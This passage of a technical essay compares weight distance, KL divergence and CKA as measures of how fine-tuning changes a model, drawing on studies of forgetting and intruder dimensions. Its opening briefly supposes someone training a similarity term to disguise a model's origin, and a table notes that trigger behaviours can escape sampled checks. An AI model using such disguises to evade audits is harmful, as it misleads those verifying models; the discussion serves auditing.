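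Davari and colleagues give the example of models of unknown origin. A researcher who downloads a tuned model can't rule out that its training included a similarity term. Someone could also add such a term deliberately, to make a heavily altered model look close to its base or to disguise which base it came from. This is hypothetical, but the results from Davari and colleagues suggest it would reduce accuracy only slightly, at least in small image networks.

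A team can also optimize a score without including it in the loss. A team that tries twenty training settings and keeps the one with the highest CKA also selects for anything that inflates CKA. Choosing among twenty settings optimizes CKA far less than thousands of gradient steps would, so the distortion should be much smaller.

In all these cases, researchers should judge the model with an index that nobody optimised, then test whether the model uses the components that dominate the score. If removing one of them from the activations leaves the outputs unchanged, the model wasn't using it, and the score without it is more informative.

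## Do weight distance and output divergence give the same answer?

Weight distance and output divergence often give different answers. Weight distance measures how far fine-tuning moved a model's parameters, and output divergence measures how much it changed the model's predictions. Predictions can change a great deal after a small weight change, or stay the same after a large one. Either measure can also disagree with CKA, which compares the model's internal activations.

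### Weight distance

Let W be one of the base model's weight matrices and W + ΔW the same matrix after fine-tuning. The relative Frobenius distance is

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, as before. For a whole model, the same formula applies to all the weights in one long list.

The relative spectral distance uses the largest singular values of ΔW and W in place of their Frobenius norms. The largest singular value of ΔW is the most the update can change the layer's output for an input of length 1. The two distances can rank updates differently. An update that changes every entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by a random amount of typical size s has a Frobenius norm of about 4,096s but a largest singular value of about 128s. A rank-1 update with the same Frobenius norm has a largest singular value of about 4,096s, because all of its change lies along one direction.

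Neither norm depends on the inputs the layer receives. Suppose two fine-tuning runs each change a single weight by 0.1, so ΔW has a norm of 0.1 in both runs under either norm. In one run, the weight multiplies an input component of size 50, and the layer's output changes by 0.1 × 50 = 5. In the other, it multiplies a component of size 0.1, and the output changes by 0.01. Contrasts like this are realistic because networks can have outlier dimensions, where activations are much larger than in other dimensions.

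A researcher who records the layer's inputs can correct for their size. If C is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x, then

average of ‖ΔWx‖² = tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

Unlike plain weight distance, the corrected version needs sample inputs, so it can miss a change if the sample lacks the text that would reveal it.

### Output divergence

For one prompt, let p(y) be the base model's probability for answer y and q(y) the tuned model's. The KL divergence has two directions:

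forward KL = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

reverse KL = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y))

Forward KL is large when the tuned model has almost stopped giving an answer that the base often gave, while reverse KL is large when the tuned model favours an answer the base rarely gave. If the base splits its probability evenly between two answers and the tuned model splits it 99% to 1%, forward KL is 1.61 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) and reverse KL is 0.64.

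KL divergence doesn't measure whether the top answer changed. Suppose the base model's logits for two answers are 2.0 and 1.9, and fine-tuning changes them to 1.9 and 2.0. The probabilities change from 52.5% and 47.5% to 47.5% and 52.5%. A model that always picks the likelier answer now gives a different one, but KL is only about 0.005 nats in either direction. If the logits instead change from 1 and 0 to 6 and 0, the top answer stays the same, but forward KL is about 1.03 nats, roughly 200 times as large.

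Which of these matters more depends on how people use the model. In the first case, a model that samples its answers would behave almost as before. The length of the answer matters too, because the KL of a whole response is the sum of the expected KLs at each token. An average of 0.005 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 1,000 tokens, so a KL value means little unless it is labelled as per token or per response.

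Output divergence, like a similarity score, depends on the inputs. If a tuned model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, and its KL divergence is 10 nats on that prompt and zero on the rest, the average is 0.001 nats, which is less than the KL for the two swapped logits. Reporting the largest values alongside the average helps only if the sample includes such a prompt.

### Where the measures part company

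Several changes from earlier sections affect one measure and not another.

| Change | Weight distance | CKA | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons reordered along with their connections | Large | 1 | 0 |
| Dimensions stretched, with the next layer's weights undoing it | Above 0, possibly large | Can fall | 0 |
| The same vector added to every input's activations | Above 0 | 1 at that layer | Above 0 if later layers respond |
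| Only the output layer changed | Above 0 | 1 in every hidden layer | Above 0 if predictions change |
| A trigger behaviour, with no trigger in the sample | Above 0 | Usually 1 | Usually 0 |

The first row shows why weight distance is of little use for comparing unrelated networks. Reordering the neurons of a typical layer gives a relative Frobenius distance of about 1.4, the same as for two unrelated matrices of equal norm. Two networks trained from different random starts could therefore compute similar functions and still be this far apart. A tuned model, however, starts at distance zero from its base, with its neurons in the same order, and the distance grows only as training changes the weights.

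Neyshabur and colleagues measured both weight distance and CKA on their tuned and scratch-trained image networks, for chest X-rays and three sets of everyday pictures. These are the distances over all the weights, not divided by any norm:

| Data | Two tuned | Two from scratch | Tuned and base | From scratch and base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 | 598 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 | 812 |
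| Quick drawings | 219 | 777 | 195 | 785 |
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 | 797 |

On X-rays, the two networks trained from scratch were only 28% further apart than the two tuned ones. But their CKA in the first block of layers was much lower, at 0.009 compared with 0.82 for the tuned pair.

Most of this disagreement probably comes from not dividing the distances by the networks' norms. If unrelated networks have roughly perpendicular weights, the squared distance between them is about the sum of their squared norms. That would give the two X-ray networks trained from scratch norms of about 181 each, and the base a norm of about 570. The same calculation on the other three datasets puts the base's norm between 550 and 567, so the assumption seems reasonable. The two tuned X-ray networks are 0.35 times the base's norm apart. The two trained from scratch are 1.41 times their own norm apart,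 as unrelated networks would be, and their absolute distance was small because their weights were small.

Squared weight distances can also separate common from accidental change, in the way described earlier for CKA. For the X-ray models, the common part is 237² − ½ × 200², or 64% of the squared change. For the other three datasets, it is 31% to 38%. Some of the common part may be unrelated to the images, because training included weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

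I would not rank the four datasets by these numbers, however.

An appendix table lists distances from the starting weights. For a tuned network, these should be the same as the distances from the base, but the table's values are much larger and put the X-ray models closest to the base instead of furthest away.

Neyshabur and colleagues also tested models at points along the straight line between two fine-tuned models' weights. Accuracy didn't drop along that line, but it did between networks trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights. A common starting point is therefore not enough to make straight-line distance meaningful. It seems to help that pretraining had already brought the weights to a region where small changes leave the model working.

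### Same starting weights, different groupings

Dubey, Bouadi and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?*, found that weights and CKA can group models differently even when the models start from the same weights. They trained four copies of a 19-million-parameter model to fill in missing database entries, each on synthetic databases from a different generator. This was pretraining, so the copies probably changed much more than they would have in a short fine-tuning run.

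The copies trained on data from the PluRel and RDB-PFN generators were comparatively close in weights, but GRDM and RelDiff were the most similar pair by linear CKA in the later half of the layers, at 0.82. PluRel and RDB-PFN had a CKA of 0.71. RDB-PFN was the outlier of the four, with a CKA of only 0.41 against GRDM.

The two models CKA rated most similar also behaved very differently. When Dubey and colleagues shuffled the links between tables in a real database, RelDiff's prediction error rose by 84%, while GRDM's rose by 5%, about as much as an untrained network's. This suggests that RelDiff relied on the links and GRDM hardly used them. CKA had compared the models only on intact databases, where this difference may not appear. The evidence is limited because there was only one copy per generator, so chance differences between training runs could affect the grouping. The GRDM data had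 also lost its text columns, so that copy differed from the others in more than its generator.

### Predicting what a model forgets

Forgetting allows a more direct comparison of the measures, because researchers can check each one against the abilities a model lost. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made this comparison in *RL's Razor* to find out why reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored answers, damages old abilities less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on answers from elsewhere.

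The main test used a small network that had learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. For an even digit, naming any even digit counted as correct, so a network could reach full accuracy with many different output distributions. The researchers tuned the network further on digits alone, using several methods with about 500 runs and intermediate checkpoints per method, and measured forgetting as the accuracy it lost on clothing. They then fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each measure of change. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

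| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Activation change, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Activation change, sum of absolute values | 0.52 |

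KL clearly performed best, but its use of outputs doesn't fully explain why, since Euclidean distance is also computed from outputs and did no better than the spectral norm of the weight change. One difference is that KL depends on the ratios between probabilities. When an answer's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the drop has little effect on Euclidean distance, but that answer alone contributes 0.46 nats to forward KL.

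The comparison leaves out CKA and the Frobenius norm, and its activation measures are plain distances, so it doesn't show how well a similarity index would do. In a separate experiment on random Wikipedia paragraphs, a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of near neighbours scored 0.94 between the base language model and a version tuned with reinforcement learning, and 0.56 between the base model and a supervised version that was about as good at the new task. The supervised version, which forgot more, had also changed more by this index, but two training methods are too few to show how closely the index tracks forgetting.

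Surprisingly, KL predicted forgetting even though Shenfeld and colleagues computed it on the new task rather than on the abilities the model lost. This is convenient because it doesn't require examples of everything the base model could do. They say they don't know the mechanism. Their best evidence that KL matters causally comes from training a model on labels chosen to be fully correct while keeping forward KL as low as possible. That model forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. But labels close to the base model's own predictions probably also require smaller changes to the weights and activations, so this experiment doesn't isolate KL from the other measures.

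### How well the result holds for language models

The fit was looser on language models. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model tuned on mathematics, science questions and tool use, R² was 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeats the R² of 0.96, which came from the small digit network. It also describes forgetting as directly proportional to KL, although the fitted curve was quadratic.

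*Retaining by Doing* (2025), a concurrent study, found a weaker relationship. Across its models, methods and datasets, KL from the base model had a Pearson correlation of 0.52 with the drop on other tasks, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. Reinforcement learning again had smaller KL and smaller drops, but a larger KL didn't always go with more forgetting. The estimates used only 100 examples each, and noise in them would weaken any correlation.

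A practical test would be to hold KL down during training and see whether the model forgets less. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tried this in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, when they taught four language models new facts from documents. Fine-tuning with a penalty on KL from the base model damaged instruction-following, mathematics and coding about as much as fine-tuning without one. This is stronger evidence against using a KL penalty to prevent forgetting than against using KL to predict it, because a penalty too weak to lower KL would give the same result.

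Their own method makes KL the main training objective. A frozen copy of the model is given the start of a document and predicts the next sentence, and the model in training learns to match those predictions without being given the start. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, ordinary fine-tuning lowered instruction-following scores by nearly 15 points and mathematics scores by over 25, while this method lowered each by less than 5. This KL is between a model given the start of the document and one without it, so it differs from the divergence between base and tuned models that Shenfeld and colleagues measured.

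Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that forgetting was very uneven across skills. Ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that had improved most in the model's earlier rounds of post-training, with a correlation of about 0.9. A single KL value could at best predict the total damage, not which skills it would affect.

### The direction of a weight change

Weight norms did poorly in the digit experiment, but they don't measure which way the weights moved. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after tuning. They call a singular vector of the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine with every singular vector of the base matrix is below a threshold. LoRA often put intruder dimensions among a matrix's ten strongest singular vectors. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and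 mostly made small adjustments to the existing singular vectors.

In RoBERTa models tuned with LoRA at different learning rates, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, measured as the loss on a sample of pretraining text. In LLaMA2-7B the correlation was 0.59.

They then edited the finished models. In one LLaMA2-7B model tuned on mathematics, shrinking the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking pretrained singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse. The two edits were similar in size but had opposite effects on forgetting, which a measure based only on the size of the change could not have shown.

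Counting intruder dimensions works less well for comparing different tuning methods. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none, yet they usually forgot more than LoRA models with the same accuracy on the new task. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* found a similar mismatch between weights and activations in an image model. It describes full fine-tuning's parameter updates as subtle, but full fine-tuning lowered CKA with the base model more than LoRA did in layers 9 to 11.

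LoRA's advantage also disappeared when Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on six tasks in a row. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, and the LoRA models lost performance on earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned ones.

### Choosing a measure

A researcher who only needs to know whether anything changed should compare the weights. If every parameter is identical and the same code runs both models, the models behave identically on every input, including triggers nobody has thought to test. No sample of activations or outputs can establish that. The number of weights that differ is less informative. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning seemed to alter only a small part of a model's weights because the bfloat16 number format rounded away many tiny updates. Training in a more precise format gave the same performance but changed weights throughout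 the model.

Weight distance is also the most direct way to find which layers training altered, since a layer's CKA can fall because of changes in earlier layers. The researcher should normalise for matrix size, because equally small changes to each weight add up to a larger distance in a larger matrix, and preferably use the version weighted by the layer's inputs. But researchers may learn little about the task from where the weights changed. Kowsher and colleagues argue that training almost any sufficiently wide slice of a pretrained weight matrix can be enough to learn a new task, and that training a few slices spread across the layers can come close to full fine-tuning. If so, where the weights changed partly depends on which ones the researcher allowed to change.

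The largest weight changes are also not necessarily the important ones. Dubey and colleagues removed the eight attention heads one at a time from the database model that relied on links between tables. One head accounted for 39.5% of the total damage, compared with 12.5% if all had mattered equally, even though the weight changes were spread almost evenly over the heads. Neyshabur and colleagues used a more informative test. They reset one part of a trained network to its starting weights and measured how much performance fell. For a fine-tuned model, this test shows directly whether the model needs the change in that part.

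Forward KL on the new task is the best-supported early warning of forgetting, but the language-model results are too mixed for it to replace tests of the old abilities. If a researcher has text that represents those abilities, KL on that text measures more directly what changed there. CKA is a poor substitute for either KL measure because it stayed high in the unlearning experiments while accuracy collapsed.

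Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input is the hardest of these tasks. If unlabelled examples of the new inputs are available, the researcher can run both models on them and compute KL, which shows where their predictions differ but not which model is right. Without examples, a similarity index may provide some information that the models' outputs on familiar inputs don't. In the HANS test, PWCCA distances computed from ordinary sentence pairs partly predicted how the BERT models would differ on misleading ones. Nobody reported KL for the same models, so it is unclear whether their output probabilities on ordinary pairs would have predicted the same differences.
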